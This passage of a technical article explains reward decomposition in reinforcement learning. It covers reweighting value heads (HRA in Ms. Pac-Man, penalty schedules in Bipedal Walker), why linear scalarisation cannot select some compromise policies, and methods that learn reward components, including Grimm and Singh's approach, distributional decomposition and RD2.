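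An example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose HRA scores how readily the agent can reach each object, and a move raises that score by 0.01 for each pellet ahead and by 0.001 for a distant ghost. With 100 pellets ahead, the move gains 10 points for pellets and loses 1 for the ghost, so the agent makes the move. With one pellet ahead, the move gains only 0.1 and still loses 1, so the agent stays away, even though the ghost is no more dangerous than before.

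Van Seijen and colleagues solved the problem by summing all the point-scoring heads and rescaling the total to between 0 and 1 before adding the ghost values. They changed the ghost multiplier to −10 to fit the new scale. Suppose that, after rescaling, the best move for points scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Moving towards the last pellet then gains 1 and loses only 0.01 for the distant ghost. A move that raises a nearby ghost's score by 0.2 loses 2, so the agent still avoids that ghost.

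After this change, the agent's scores kept rising instead of falling back. They rose more slowly at first, which the researchers attribute to shorter games that gave the agent fewer chances to update its tables. Because the scale for points changed too, going from −1,000 to −10 didn't make the agent a hundred times less cautious. The main effect was that one remaining pellet could attract the agent as strongly as a hundred pellets.

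The rescaled agent no longer weighed points against safety in a fixed ratio, because each pellet counted for more as fewer remained. The adjustment worked, but the total value was no longer a weighted sum of the component values with constant weights.

Changing the weights didn't make the tables out of date, because the tables described an agent that moves at random whatever the weights are. For the same reason, the tables couldn't show how the agent playing the game would behave after the change, so the researchers had to run the game to find out.

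### A smaller penalty early in training

In Bipedal Walker Hardcore, MacGlashan and colleagues changed a weight to help a robot learn, not to change its final goal. A robot that moves at random is much more likely to fall than to walk forward, so early in training the penalty for falling influenced its actions more than the reward for progress did. The predictions for progress were also close to zero, which indicated that the robot often did not move forward. It could avoid the penalty by standing still, but then it had little chance to discover how to walk.

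The researchers therefore started training with a penalty weight of 0.01 and raised it to its normal value of 1 during training. The robot could then try walking while the penalty for falling was small, and learn to avoid falling as the penalty grew. Over ten training runs, this significantly increased the robot's average forward progress during the first 200,000 updates.

The split made this schedule easier to apply because the head for falling always learned from the unweighted penalty, so its learning target didn't jump when the weight changed. Its correct value could still change as the robot's behaviour did, but the head could track this through further training. An agent with only a total value would have to learn from a reward that changed each time the weight did.

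The schedule mainly helped early learning, and MacGlashan and colleagues note that their agent eventually learns a good policy on this course without it. According to the paper, the weight is close to 1 after a million updates, but the printed formula would bring it there within about 10,000. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to test how much the speed of the increase matters.

### Weights scheduled by a language model

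The Bipedal Walker schedule required people to diagnose the problem and choose a remedy. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for this instead. Before training, the model writes one extra reward component and a set of formulas that calculate weights from the average and variance of each component's returns. Every 100 rounds of training, it receives the robot's recent results on each component and picks a formula. The resulting weights determine how strongly each component affects the next policy updates.

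Huang and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks with legged robots, robotic hands and a drone. They compared it with PPO, which learned from the summed reward, and with HD-PPO, an earlier method that changes the weights according to one hand-written formula. The new method scored 6.48% higher than PPO on average and 5.52% higher than HD-PPO.

Part of this gain came from the extra reward component. Without it, the scores in the paper give an average improvement over PPO of about 4.3%, and less than 1% on the four-legged Ant task. To test whether the language model's choices mattered, the researchers had the program pick formulas at random, or had the language model set the weights directly without a formula. In both cases the average score was slightly below PPO's, so changing the weights was not helpful in itself. The experiments didn't include an agent with separate value heads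 and constant, equal weights, so they don't show how much of the gain came from splitting the value and how much from the schedule.

Some of the language model's formulas also depend on the units of the components. One weights each component in proportion to its average return. If a designer multiplied one positive component by ten, for example by measuring distance in decimetres instead of metres, the formula would also increase its weight.

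### What a weight means depends on the scale

Any weighted sum has a version of this problem. Multiplying a component by 100 and dividing its weight by 100 leaves the total unchanged:

$$w_i R_i = \frac{w_i}{100}\,\big(100\,R_i\big)$$

A weight of 1 on risk means little until someone specifies the units, so two components with equal weights aren't necessarily equally important. If the delivery robot loses 20 points per collision, a weight of 1 leads it to take the long route. If the designers record each collision as 2,000 cents of damage instead, they need a weight of 0.01 to get the same behaviour.

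This is a practical difficulty for designers who want to combine components from different sources. Simpkins and Isbell wanted programmers to be able to reuse separately written modules without rewriting their rewards. In their rabbit test, the food module earned 1 point for a meal and lost 0.1 on every other step, while the wolf module lost 1 point for meeting the wolf and gained 0.1 on every other step. These scales were compatible because the same people chose both. The tenfold increase in the wolf rewards, which lowered the summing agent's score, simulated a module that another programmer had written on a different scale.

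Simpkins and Isbell also describe a proof by Bhat, Isbell and Mateas that no ideal method of combining modules exists when there are at least three actions. The proof treats the modules as voters and applies Arrow's theorem, a result about the limits of voting systems. An ideal method would accept any set of modules and choose an action that every module prefers whenever there is one. Its choice between two actions wouldn't depend on a third, rescaling a module's values wouldn't change its choice, and no single module would always win.

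When an agent adds the components' values, rescaling one component's reward can change which action it chooses. Arbi-Q avoids this by selecting a module instead of adding values, but its aggregator needs a separate reward. To design that reward, someone must still decide, as they would when choosing weights, how much food is worth a given risk from the wolf.

Scaling every component to the same numerical range doesn't determine the right weights either. A component's range depends on the situations in which it is measured, and it can change as the agent learns. In Ms. Pac-Man, rescaling helped because the researchers wanted the last pellets to count for more. In a task where a small remaining reward should stay small, the same rescaling could lead an agent to take a large risk for little benefit. Changing a weight can also have unintended effects if a learned component contains reward that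 belongs to another one.

### Compromises that no weights can select

Even with well-chosen scales, linear weights can't reach every sensible compromise. Suppose three policies give customers A and B the following returns:

- (10, 0), which serves only A
- (0, 10), which serves only B
- (4, 4), which serves both

No policy on this list beats the third for both customers, so a person could reasonably choose it as the fair option. With non-negative weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, the policies have weighted totals of $10w_A$, $10w_B$ and $4(w_A + w_B)$. The larger of the first two totals is at least their average, $5(w_A + w_B)$, so the third policy never has the highest total unless both weights are zero and all three policies tie.

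On a graph with one axis for each customer, the compromise at (4, 4) lies below the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), which passes through (5, 5). A compromise worth (6, 6) would lie above the line, and equal weights would select it. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) uses the term "convex hull" for the policies that are best under some linear weights. The full set of reasonable trade-offs, called the Pareto front, contains every policy that no other policy beats on one objective without doing worse on another, and it can include policies outside the convex hull. The convex coverage set that Alegre and colleagues build therefore contains a best policy for any linear weights, but may leave out (4, 4).

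This matters less if the operator cares only about long-run averages. A robot that tosses a coin each morning and serves A or B all day averages 5 points for each customer, which is better for both than the compromise. But each day, one customer gets nothing. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to judge such cases. Let $G$ be the list of component returns from one run, and let $u$ be a utility function that turns this list into a single score. The operator can average the returns and then score the result, $u(\mathbb{E}[G])$, or score each run and then average the scores, $\mathbb{E}[u(G)]$.

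If the operator cares about whichever customer does worse, $u$ is the smaller of the two returns, and the two methods select different policies.

| Policy | Score of the average returns | Average score of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Serve only A | 0 | 0 |
| Serve only B | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 5 | 0 |
| Serve both | 4 | 4 |

With a weighted sum, it makes no difference whether the components are combined before or after averaging over runs. With other functions, designers have to decide which order they mean. Mertens and colleagues contrast a company that processes many videos a day and cares about its average results with a patient who will go through a treatment only once.

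### Nonlinear rules and what they cost

Several aggregators can select the compromise. One is Chebyshev scalarisation, which measures how far each policy falls short of an ideal point. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, describe a version that sets the ideal slightly above the best value found for each component. The agent then picks the action with the smallest weighted shortfall on its worst component:

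$$\arg\min_a \max_i\; w_i\,\big|Q_i(s,a) - z_i\big|$$

where $z_i$ is the ideal value for component $i$. If the ideal is (10, 10) and both weights are 0.5, the policies that serve one customer each score 5, because they miss the ideal by 10 points for the other customer. The compromise misses by 6 points for each and scores 3, so it wins.

Thresholded lexicographic ordering instead sets a minimum for some objectives and then maximises another. If the operator requires at least 3 points for A and then as many as possible for B, the policies worth (10, 0) and (4, 4) qualify, and the method chooses (4, 4) because it earns more for B. A minimum may also be easier to explain to an operator than a weight, because it is in the component's own units.

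These rules make learning harder. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) points out that rewards are no longer additive under a nonlinear rule, which breaks the equation that Q-learning relies on. Q-learning adds the next reward to the value of everything that follows, so it can ignore what the agent has already earned. But past rewards matter if the rule sets a minimum of 3 points for A, because a robot that has already earned them should go to B, while one in the same place with no points should go to A. Designers can solve this by adding the rewards earned so far to the state, but the agent then has many more states to learn about.

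Chebyshev scalarisation also isn't guaranteed to settle on a policy from the Pareto front, and someone still has to choose its weights. Shah and Jeewa tested it alongside linear weights by training a separate agent for each of 11 weightings of two objectives, or 64 weightings of three. With both methods, agents often lost good trade-offs they had found earlier in training, and both methods favoured some parts of the Pareto front over others.

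Pareto Q-learning learns many trade-offs at once and lets a person pick one at the end, so no weights have to be chosen in advance. In Shah and Jeewa's version of Deep Sea Treasure, it learned much faster than the methods that used weights. However, it keeps its values in a table and needs a lot of memory, so it scales poorly to larger environments. *gTLO* (2022) presents a nonlinear method for deep networks, because earlier methods that could handle many different preferences relied on linear weights.

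Designers can sometimes keep linear weights by adding a component, such as the delivery firm's "speed while intact". Mertens and colleagues show that this works for any nonlinear effect within a single time step. It doesn't work in general for effects that depend on a whole run or on averages over many runs, because once the agent has added up the rewards, it can only form a weighted sum of the totals.

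A single task can cause both immediate and long-term harm. Mertens and colleagues describe a company that assigns three employees to three tasks involving toxic substances. An employee's daily dose depends on the task's toxicity and the employee's skill. If the most skilled employee always does the most toxic task, their average dose is 17.5 units a day, below the level of 25 around which the researchers' curve for immediate harm rises most steeply. Over 30 days, however, the total is 525, well above the corresponding level of 400 for longer exposure. The second most skilled employee could take some of the shifts, but would receive an average of 28 units on those days, above the daily level of 25. A good schedule has to account for both kinds of harm, and Mertens and colleagues argue that existing methods handle only one timescale at a time.

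## Can an agent discover the components by comparing behaviours?

Many environments return only a total reward, so a person has no separate components to reweight. An algorithm can try to infer the components, but infinitely many splits fit the same total, so it needs a rule for choosing between them.

Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, point out two splits that are always available and never useful. One gives each of the $n$ components an equal share of every reward. The other puts the whole reward into one component and leaves the rest at zero. In the RD2 paper, Lin and colleagues describe a whole family of others. For any function $f$ of the agent's position, the components

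$$R_1 = R + f, \qquad R_2 = -f$$

also add up to the reward. If $f$ is 3 in the delivery robot's depot and 0 elsewhere, one component pays the robot 3 points for standing in the depot and the other takes them away again.

More data can narrow the choice of components. *LOD* (2025) presents a method for finding a few shared objectives that together explain how the rewards of all the agents in a group vary over time. With only one agent and one total reward, there are no other rewards to compare. Two methods from 2019 compare behaviours instead. They look for components that would lead an agent to act differently if it pursued each one separately.

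### Rewards that an agent can collect separately

Grimm and Singh think of each component as a resource. In a good split, an agent that sets out to collect one resource gets plenty of it and little of the others. Let $\pi_j^*$ be the own-optimal policy for component $j$, and let $U_i^{\pi_j^*}(s)$ be the expected discounted sum of component $i$ when the agent starts in state $s$ and follows that policy. Two averages over starting states then measure how good a split is:

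$$
\begin{aligned}
J_{\text{nontrivial}} &= \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_i U_i^{\pi_i^*}(s)\Big] \\
J_{\text{independent}} &= \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_{i \neq j} U_i^{\pi_j^*}(s)\Big]
\end{aligned}
$$

$J_{\text{nontrivial}}$ measures how much the policies collect of their own reward components, and $J_{\text{independent}}$ measures how much they collect of each other's. The algorithm looks for the split that maximises $J_{\text{nontrivial}} - J_{\text{independent}}$.

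Suppose the delivery robot can earn 10 points by serving customer A or 10 by serving customer B, but has only enough battery to serve one.

| Split | Own components | Other components | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component per customer | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Equal shares | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Everything in one component | 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |

In the last row, the second component is always zero, so every policy is equally good for it. The score depends on whether the policy the robot happens to learn for that component serves a customer.

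The criterion depends on which rewards an agent can collect separately, and these may not be the ones a person wants to weigh separately. If one trip always served both A and B, either policy would collect both rewards, and the split by customer would score 0. An operator who cares more about A than B would still want that split.

### Training the split

Grimm and Singh use a neural network that receives the state and outputs a number $F_i(s)$ for each component. A softmax function turns these numbers into shares of the reward:

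$$R_i(s) = R(s)\,\frac{\exp(F_i(s))}{\sum_j \exp(F_j(s))}$$

If the reward is 10 and the network outputs 2 and 0, the shares are 88% and 12%, so the component rewards are 8.8 and 1.2. The shares are always positive and add up to 1, so one component can't add reward that another subtracts.

But this also means every component has the same sign as the total. If the robot delivers a parcel and hits something on the same step, its reward is 10 − 20 = −10, and the softmax can only divide the −10. Penalties would distort the score too. If the delivery policy caused collisions worth −4 points, $J_{\text{independent}}$ would fall by 4 and the split would look better. Grimm and Singh limited all Atari rewards to between 0 and 1, so their Atari results don't show how the method would handle a trade-off between speed and safety.

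Each component also has its own DQN, which learns a policy for that component. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent picks a component at random and plays an episode with that component's DQN, sometimes exploring.
2. Every DQN learns from the stored experience, using its own component's reward instead of the total.
3. The program takes some stored states as starting points, resets the environment to each one, and runs every component's policy from there for ten steps.
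4. The program adds up what each component paid during each run, and adjusts the split to raise the score.

The last step increases a component's share of the rewards that its own policy reaches and reduces its share of the rewards that other policies reach. A component whose policy tends to visit customer A will therefore get more of A's reward, which strengthens the policy's incentive to visit A.

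The third step needs an environment that the program can reset to a chosen state. This is easy with a game emulator that can save its state, but nobody can return a real robot to the same moment in the same traffic.

### Four rewards in four corners

Grimm and Singh first tried the method on a 5 by 5 grid with a reward in each corner. Reaching a corner sent the agent to a random cell. With two components, each covered the two corners in one half of the grid. With three, one component covered the top two corners, and the bottom two had one each. With four, each corner had its own component.

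Some runs failed. In one, all four corners ended up in a single component. In another, three corners shared a component and the fourth had its own, which left two components empty. Both runs had lower scores than a successful one, so researchers can use the score to detect a bad split.

The failures arose because the policies and the split depend on each other. A policy can learn only if its component contains some reward, and a component gains a share of a reward only if its policy reaches that reward. If a component becomes empty before its policy has found any reward, the policy may never learn and the component may stay empty.

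To prevent this, Grimm and Singh gave more weight to components whose own policies earned little. Each term in $J_{\text{nontrivial}}$ gets the weight

$$\alpha_i(s) = 10\,\frac{\exp(-2U_i^{\pi_i^*}(s))}{\sum_j \exp(-2U_j^{\pi_j^*}(s))}.$$

If one policy earns 1 point of its own component and another earns 0, their weights are about 1.2 and 8.8, so training concentrates on the component that is close to becoming empty. This weighting made failures much rarer. The researchers still trained every split four times and kept the run with the best score, so their results don't show what a typical single run would produce.

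### Clean splits by location

They then applied the method to three Atari games, Assault, Pac-Man and Seaquest, with two, three, five or eight components. They call a split saturated if every reward goes entirely to one component, and measure this with

$$\text{saturation}(s) = \frac{\max_i R_i(s)/R(s) - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}.$$

Saturation is 0 if all components get equal shares and 1 if one component gets everything. With two components, a 97% share for one gives a saturation of 0.94. The averages for the three games ranged from 0.940 to 0.995, based on the rewards that a random policy collected.

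Grimm and Singh prove that the best split is saturated if changing the split has little effect on the total reward that the policies collect. This is because the score is highest when each reward goes to the component whose policy reaches it most, so sharing it between components doesn't raise the score. But high saturation doesn't show that a split is useful, because the trivial split, which puts all the reward in one component, has the maximum saturation of 1.

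To see what the components represented, the researchers ran a random policy for 100,000 steps and recorded the player's position whenever a component produced a reward. In Assault, they recorded the horizontal position of the player's laser instead. The components generally produced rewards in different parts of the screen, especially when there were few components.

Another of their theorems helps explain this. Suppose that rewards are never negative, and that the policy for component $i$ collects at least $C$ points more of that component than the policy for component $j$ does. The share of discounted time that the two policies spend in different states must then be at least

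$$\frac{(1-\gamma)\,C}{2R_{\max}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and a difference of 2 points, this is 10%. States can differ in many ways besides location, but sending the policies to different places is a simple way to meet the requirement. The ten-step runs may strengthen this tendency, because an agent can't go far in ten steps.

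A reward split cleanly by location may be useless to a person. Someone watching Pac-Man might want to separate eating pellets from eating ghosts, but both happen throughout the maze. If one component covers the left half and another the right half, changing their weights won't make the agent take fewer risks around ghosts.

The learned policies usually led to rewards. Grimm and Singh compared them with policies from independently controllable factors, a method that ignores the reward and looks for features of the state that an agent can change one at a time. On the grid, that method learned four policies, each moving in a fixed direction, while the reward-based policies went to the four corners. In Seaquest with two components, the reward-based policies had an average value of 57.95, compared with 4.17 for the other method. In Pac-Man with eight components, however, the reward-based policies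 did slightly worse, with 65.43 against 72.15.

The researchers also trained an agent to choose between the learned policies instead of individual moves. In Seaquest and Assault, its score rose faster than an ordinary DQN's but levelled off lower, as expected for an agent with fewer ways to behave.

### A distribution for each component

In *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Lin, Zhao and colleagues wanted a method that would work without resets and also improve the agent's play. They started from Rainbow, an improved version of DQN that estimates the probability of each of 51 possible returns instead of only the average return. The same six researchers proposed RD2 a year later.

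Their network has a head for each component, which estimates the probabilities of that component's possible returns, $Z_i$. Each head covers fewer values than Rainbow does, 25 with two components or 17 with three, so that the network stays about the same size. The agent observes only the total reward, so the heads can't learn from separate targets. Instead, the network combines their distributions by convolution, which adds up the probabilities of all the ways to reach a given total:

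$$P(Z_1 + Z_2 = v) = \sum_k P(Z_1 = k)\,P(Z_2 = v - k)$$

Training compares the combined distribution with a target based on the total reward and the action with the highest average total in the next state. The heads together therefore describe the joint policy.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the components are independent, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they usually aren't. If two components each return 0 or 1 with equal probability, the distribution of their total depends on how they are related.

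| Relationship | Total of 0 | Total of 1 | Total of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Always together | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Never together | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The average total is 1 in all three cases, so an agent that compares averages could still choose well. But assuming independence can distort the components. If the two rewards always come together, the total is 0 or 2. Independent heads can reproduce this exactly only if one head is constant and the other produces all the variation, which is close to putting the whole reward in one component.

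In one maze that Zhang and colleagues built, collecting either reward closed off the other, and in another the agent got both or neither. When given the true components, their method for predicting how components vary together produced distributions close to the real ones. It also found positive correlations in Gopher and UpNDown, two of the games that Lin and colleagues used. In Gopher, the player has to remove holes in the ground before killing a monster, so the rewards for the two events tend to come together.

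The correlations matter more when an agent has to meet several requirements at once. In another of Zhang and colleagues' mazes, the agent had to earn more than 0.6 points from each of three colours. It succeeded significantly more often when it used the joint distribution than when it combined separate predictions for each colour.

Lin and colleagues also tried a version without the independence assumption, in which each component's distribution depended on the returns of the components before it. It did much worse. They believe the simpler version, which assumes independence, does better because it has more samples to learn from. But to keep the network small, they allowed each component only four possible values in the dependent version, compared with 17 in the simpler one, so the coarser predictions could also explain the result.

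### Making the components disagree

Convolution alone doesn't rule out trivial splits, since one head could predict the whole return while the others always predict zero. Lin and colleagues therefore added a training term that favours heads with different preferences. For each pair of heads, the program finds the action with the highest average return under each head. It then measures how much the total-return distributions for those two actions differ, using a measure based on the KL divergence. The added term rewards a larger difference, with a small weight of 0.0001.

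At the delivery robot's junction, for example, a delivery head would prefer the short route and a risk head the long one. The program would compare the distributions of total return for the two routes. If both heads preferred the long route, the program would be comparing that route's distribution with itself.

The comparison needs only the network's predictions for the current state. The program never has to follow a component's policy during training, so it doesn't need to reset the environment.

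The heads also need a way to become different, because they all start with the same state features and the same target. The researchers first tried giving each head its own portion of the features, but this didn't separate the components well enough. In the final version, each head has a label, and the network multiplies the state features by numbers it learns for that label.

### Six games against Rainbow

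Lin and colleagues tested the method on Seaquest, Asterix, Gopher, StarGunner, Hero and UpNDown, with two or three components and three training runs per version. They report that it did significantly better than Rainbow on these games. Three components worked better than two in Seaquest and UpNDown, which have more complicated rules. In Gopher and Asterix, two components did about as well as three, and sometimes better.

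The researchers also removed parts of the method and found that each one mattered. To their surprise, the term that makes the heads' outputs differ improved the agent's scores as well as separating the components. Scores fell when each head had all 51 possible values, so the advantage over Rainbow doesn't seem to come from smaller distributions being easier to learn.

Better scores don't show that the heads found the real sources of reward. In the reviews that NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper, one reviewer asked why the method improved performance even when there was only one source of reward. In that case there is nothing to separate, so at least part of the gain must have another cause. Another reviewer noted that the researchers had tried only two or three components and hadn't compared their method with other ways of splitting rewards. Lin and colleagues explain that HRA needs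 people to prepare the state by hand and that Grimm and Singh's method needs resets. The writer of the review summary asked how the researchers had chosen the six games and whether the choice might have been unconsciously biased.

### Surfacing and shooting in Seaquest

In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine that shoots sharks, rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. The network predicts each component's return but not its immediate reward, so Lin and colleagues worked out the rewards afterwards:

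$$R_i = Z_i - \gamma Z_i'$$

Here $Z_i$ is component $i$'s return before a step and $Z_i'$ is its return afterwards. The researchers used the averages of both. Suppose one head's average falls from 3 to 2.5, the other's stays at 2, and the discount factor is 0.9. The components' rewards are then 3 − 0.9 × 2.5 = 0.75 and 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2. Their sum, 0.95, may differ slightly from the true reward because the predictions are estimates.

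With two components, the first was usually larger when the submarine was near the surface, rescuing divers and refilling its oxygen, and the second was larger when it shot sharks. The separation was incomplete. In the six moments the paper illustrates, the larger component ranged from 0.58 to 0.98 out of a reward of about 1, and in two of them the split was roughly 60 to 40.

The heads also favoured different actions, the first going up and the second going down while firing. When the researchers let each head control the submarine alone, the first kept it near the surface, while the second attacked sharks and soon ran out of oxygen. This is probably because the heads learned returns for the joint policy. Under that policy the whole agent surfaced in time, so the shooting head didn't have to learn to do so itself.

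A person would recognise surfacing and shooting as different aims, which makes this split more useful than one between two halves of a maze. But the submarine surfaces at the top of the screen and mostly shoots sharks lower down, so the example can't show whether the heads separated the events or the locations.

### Components tied to one agent

Lin and colleagues call the recovered rewards "arbitrary" because the agent observes only their total. If one head raised its predictions for every action in a state by 1 point and the other lowered its predictions by 1, the total and each head's preferred action would stay the same. Training would therefore not correct the change, but the recovered rewards would be different. One component could appear to give a large reward on a step where the game gave none, with the other component cancelling it out. A NeurIPS reviewer asked the researchers to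 examine moments like these.

The method also recovers rewards only for steps that the agent took. A researcher calculates each reward from the agent's predictions before and after a step, and those predictions assume that the agent will continue with its own policy. The method doesn't produce a function that gives each component's reward for any state and action. In the RD2 paper, Lin and colleagues note that this makes it hard to use the components to train a new agent. RD2 learns such a function, and splits the reward according to which state features each component needs rather than how policies behave.

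## How does RD2 find components by limiting what each one can see?

Lin and colleagues illustrate RD2 with Monster-Treasure, their test in which an agent looks for treasure while a monster wanders. The agent gains points for finding the treasure and loses them for bumping into the monster, but it receives only the total. The treasure reward depends only on the positions of the agent and the treasure, and the monster penalty depends only on the positions of the agent and the monster. RD2 therefore looks for components that each depend on as little of the state as possible, but no component's features may be a subset of another's.

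These criteria don't refer to any policy or to what happens after the reward. In NeurIPS's published reviews of the paper by Lin and colleagues, one reviewer called the approach "dynamics-blind" because it doesn't account for how the environment changes from one step to the next.

Lin and colleagues' paper is titled *RD2: Reward Decomposition with Representation Disentanglement* in the PDF, but on the conference website the title ends in "Representation Decomposition". The second title fits the method better because a disentangled representation usually separates the different sources of variation in the data, whereas RD2's components can share features. In Monster-Treasure, for example, both components need the agent's position.

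### Measuring information with entropy

"As little of the state as possible" needs a measure, and Lin and colleagues use entropy, which describes how uncertain a quantity is. For a quantity $X$ that takes each value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, the entropy in bits is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. A position that is equally likely to be any of 16 cells has 4 bits, because it takes four yes-or-no questions to find the right cell. Two such positions, if independent, have 8 bits together, and a feature that never changes has 0 bits.

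Conditional entropy, written $H(X \mid Y)$, is the average uncertainty that remains about $X$ when $Y$ is known. Suppose $X$ is whether the agent has reached the treasure. If $Y$ contains the positions of both the agent and the treasure, the conditional entropy is 0. If $Y$ contains only the agent's position, some uncertainty remains, because the treasure could be elsewhere.

### Two definitions

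Lin and colleagues start with a state that consists of separate features, such as the positions of the agent, the monster and the treasure. A sub-state is a selection of these features. For component $i$, they first collect every sub-state that predicts the component's reward $r_i$ as well as possible, given the action $a$:

$$M_i = \Big\{\hat{s} \subset s \;:\; H(r_i \mid \hat{s}, a) = \min_{\bar{s} \subset s} H(r_i \mid \bar{s}, a)\Big\}$$

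The minimum may be above 0, because no feature can perfectly predict a reward that is partly random. The minimal sufficient sub-state $s_i$ is the member of $M_i$ with the lowest entropy. For example, the positions of the agent, the monster and the treasure together predict the monster penalty perfectly, but so do the positions of the agent and the monster alone. Including the treasure's position raises the entropy without improving the prediction, so the minimal sufficient sub-state leaves it out.

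The second definition compares whole splits. Let $\hat{s}_i$ be the minimal sufficient sub-state for a candidate component $\hat{r}_i$. A split into $K$ components is K-minimal if it has the lowest total entropy,

$$\min_{\{\hat{r}_i\}} \sum_{i=1}^{K} H(\hat{s}_i),$$

among all splits that meet two conditions:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \hat{r}_i = r \quad\text{and}\quad \hat{s}_i \not\subseteq \hat{s}_j \ \text{ for all } i \neq j.$$

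The components have to add up to the reward, and each must depend on something that every other component can do without.

Lin and colleagues list four bad splits of the Monster-Treasure reward. The table adds made-up entropies, assuming that the three positions are independent and have 4 bits of entropy each. Here $f$ stands for any function of the agent's position.

| Split | Features of component 1 | Features of component 2 | Total entropy | Is one set a subset of the other? |
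|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the reward each | All | All | 24 bits | Yes |
| Everything and nothing | All | None | 12 bits | Yes |
| Reward plus $f$, minus $f$ | All | Agent | 16 bits | Yes |
| Monster plus half the treasure, half the treasure | All | Agent, treasure | 20 bits | Yes |
| Monster, treasure | Agent, monster | Agent, treasure | 16 bits | No |

The subset rule excludes all four bad splits. Without it, minimizing total entropy would select the useless split that puts everything in one component.

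The entropy rule excludes other splits. Suppose one component adds a point whenever the treasure is in the left half of the grid, and the other subtracts it. The monster component then also needs the treasure's column, which has 2 bits. The subset rule allows this split because neither set of features contains the other, but the entropy rule rejects it because its total is 18 bits, compared with 16 for the plain split.

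### Rewards that depend on shared features

The definitions still allow many splits. Both components already include the agent's position among their features, so adding $f$ to the monster component and subtracting it from the treasure component leaves both sets of features unchanged. The total entropy is still 16 bits, so the new split is as good as the plain one. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that several splits can be K-minimal, but their example is harmless because it only swaps the order of the components.

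Statisticians have the same problem when they add up terms that share variables. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two yes-or-no variables, where four models seem to describe different interactions, such as "and" and "or", but make identical predictions. The paper's remedy is to let a term for several variables contain only what terms with fewer variables can't explain. In Monster-Treasure, anything that depended on the agent's position alone would then get its own term.

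RD2 can't use this remedy directly, because a component with only the agent's position would break the subset rule. The rule could also affect real sources of reward. If the agent lost a point for entering one muddy cell, the penalty would depend only on the agent's position, so RD2's definition would require it to share a component with the monster or the treasure. A person then couldn't change the weight on mud alone.

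### Masks and reward predictors

Atari games don't provide a list of the features on each screen, and a program can't easily measure the entropy of millions of possible screens. Lin and colleagues therefore replace the definitions with losses that a neural network can minimise.

A convolutional network first turns the last four screens into a feature map $f(s)$ with 64 numbers for each cell of an 11 by 11 grid, or 7,744 features in total. Each cell describes one region of the screen. For each component, the network also produces a mask $m_i(s)$, which contains a number between 0 and 1 for every feature. It multiplies the two, feature by feature:

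$$\hat{s}_i = f(s) \odot m_i(s)$$

A mask value near 1 leaves a feature almost unchanged, and a value near 0 almost removes it. The mask depends on the state because objects move. A mask that follows the monster, for instance, has to let through a different part of the feature map on each step.

A separate reward predictor $g_i$ then calculates each component from its masked features and the action, so that $r_i = g_i(\hat{s}_i, a)$. Because the predictor has no other inputs, the masked features always contain enough information about the state to determine the component. This avoids the search for sufficient sub-states in the first definition.

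Training combines three losses, each with its own coefficient:

$$
\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{sum}} &= \Big(r - \sum_i g_i(\hat{s}_i,a)\Big)^2 \\
L_{\text{mini}} &= \sum_i H(\hat{s}_i) \\
L_{\text{div}} &= -\sum_{i \neq j} H(\hat{s}_i \mid \hat{s}_j)
\end{aligned}
$$

The sum loss $L_{\text{sum}}$ trains the predicted components to add up to the true reward. The compactness loss $L_{\text{mini}}$ favours masks that let little information through. The diversity loss $L_{\text{div}}$ replaces the subset rule, which only requires each component to have some information of its own, and encourages each to have as much as possible. A second version of the diversity loss uses $H(r_i \mid \hat{s}_j, a)$, which is high when one component's features are bad at predicting another component's reward.

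### Stand-ins for entropy

The compactness loss and both diversity losses still contain entropies, which would take too long to estimate during training. For compactness, Lin and colleagues use a rule for continuous quantities: multiplying a quantity by a constant $c$ changes its entropy by $\log |c|$. Halving every value, for example, lowers the entropy by 1 bit. For a fixed mask, this gives

$$H(\hat{s}_i) = H(f(s)) + \sum_l \log m_{i,l},$$

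where $l$ runs over the features. The first term doesn't depend on the mask, so the researchers drop it. They then replace the sum of the logarithms with the logarithm of the sum, which is never smaller and avoids extremely negative numbers:

$$L_{\text{mini}} \approx \sum_i \log \sum_l m_{i,l}(s)$$

The compactness loss has become a measure of mask size.

One reviewer asked whether the rule still holds when each feature has its own multiplier. It holds if the mask is fixed, but the Atari masks change with the state, so the formula is only an approximation in Atari.

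A more basic problem is that shrinking a feature doesn't hide it. The entropy of a continuous quantity depends on its units, so a distance has lower entropy in metres than in millimetres, although both numbers contain the same information. A mask value of 0.01 lowers a feature's entropy in the same way, and a predictor can undo it by multiplying the feature by 100. A small mask value makes a feature harder to use, but only 0 removes it. A mask that depends on the state can also carry information. If it shrank the agent's features whenever the monster was near, a predictor could learn something about the monster from features that describe only the agent.

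For the first diversity loss, Lin and colleagues compare the masks:

$$L_{\text{div1}} = -\sum_{i \neq j} \log \sum_l \max\big(0,\; m_{i,l}(s) - m_{j,l}(s)\big)$$

The inner sum measures how much mask $i$ lets through that mask $j$ doesn't. If the masks contain only zeros and ones, and one component's features are a subset of another's, the sum is 0 and the loss is infinite. With values in between, a feature that both components use can also add to the sum. For example, the agent's row adds 0.4 if mask $i$ has 0.9 there and mask $j$ has 0.5. Lin and colleagues justify this formula by its similarity to the compactness loss and don't derive it from conditional entropy.

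The second version trains an extra network, $g_{ij}$, to predict component $i$'s reward from component $j$'s features:

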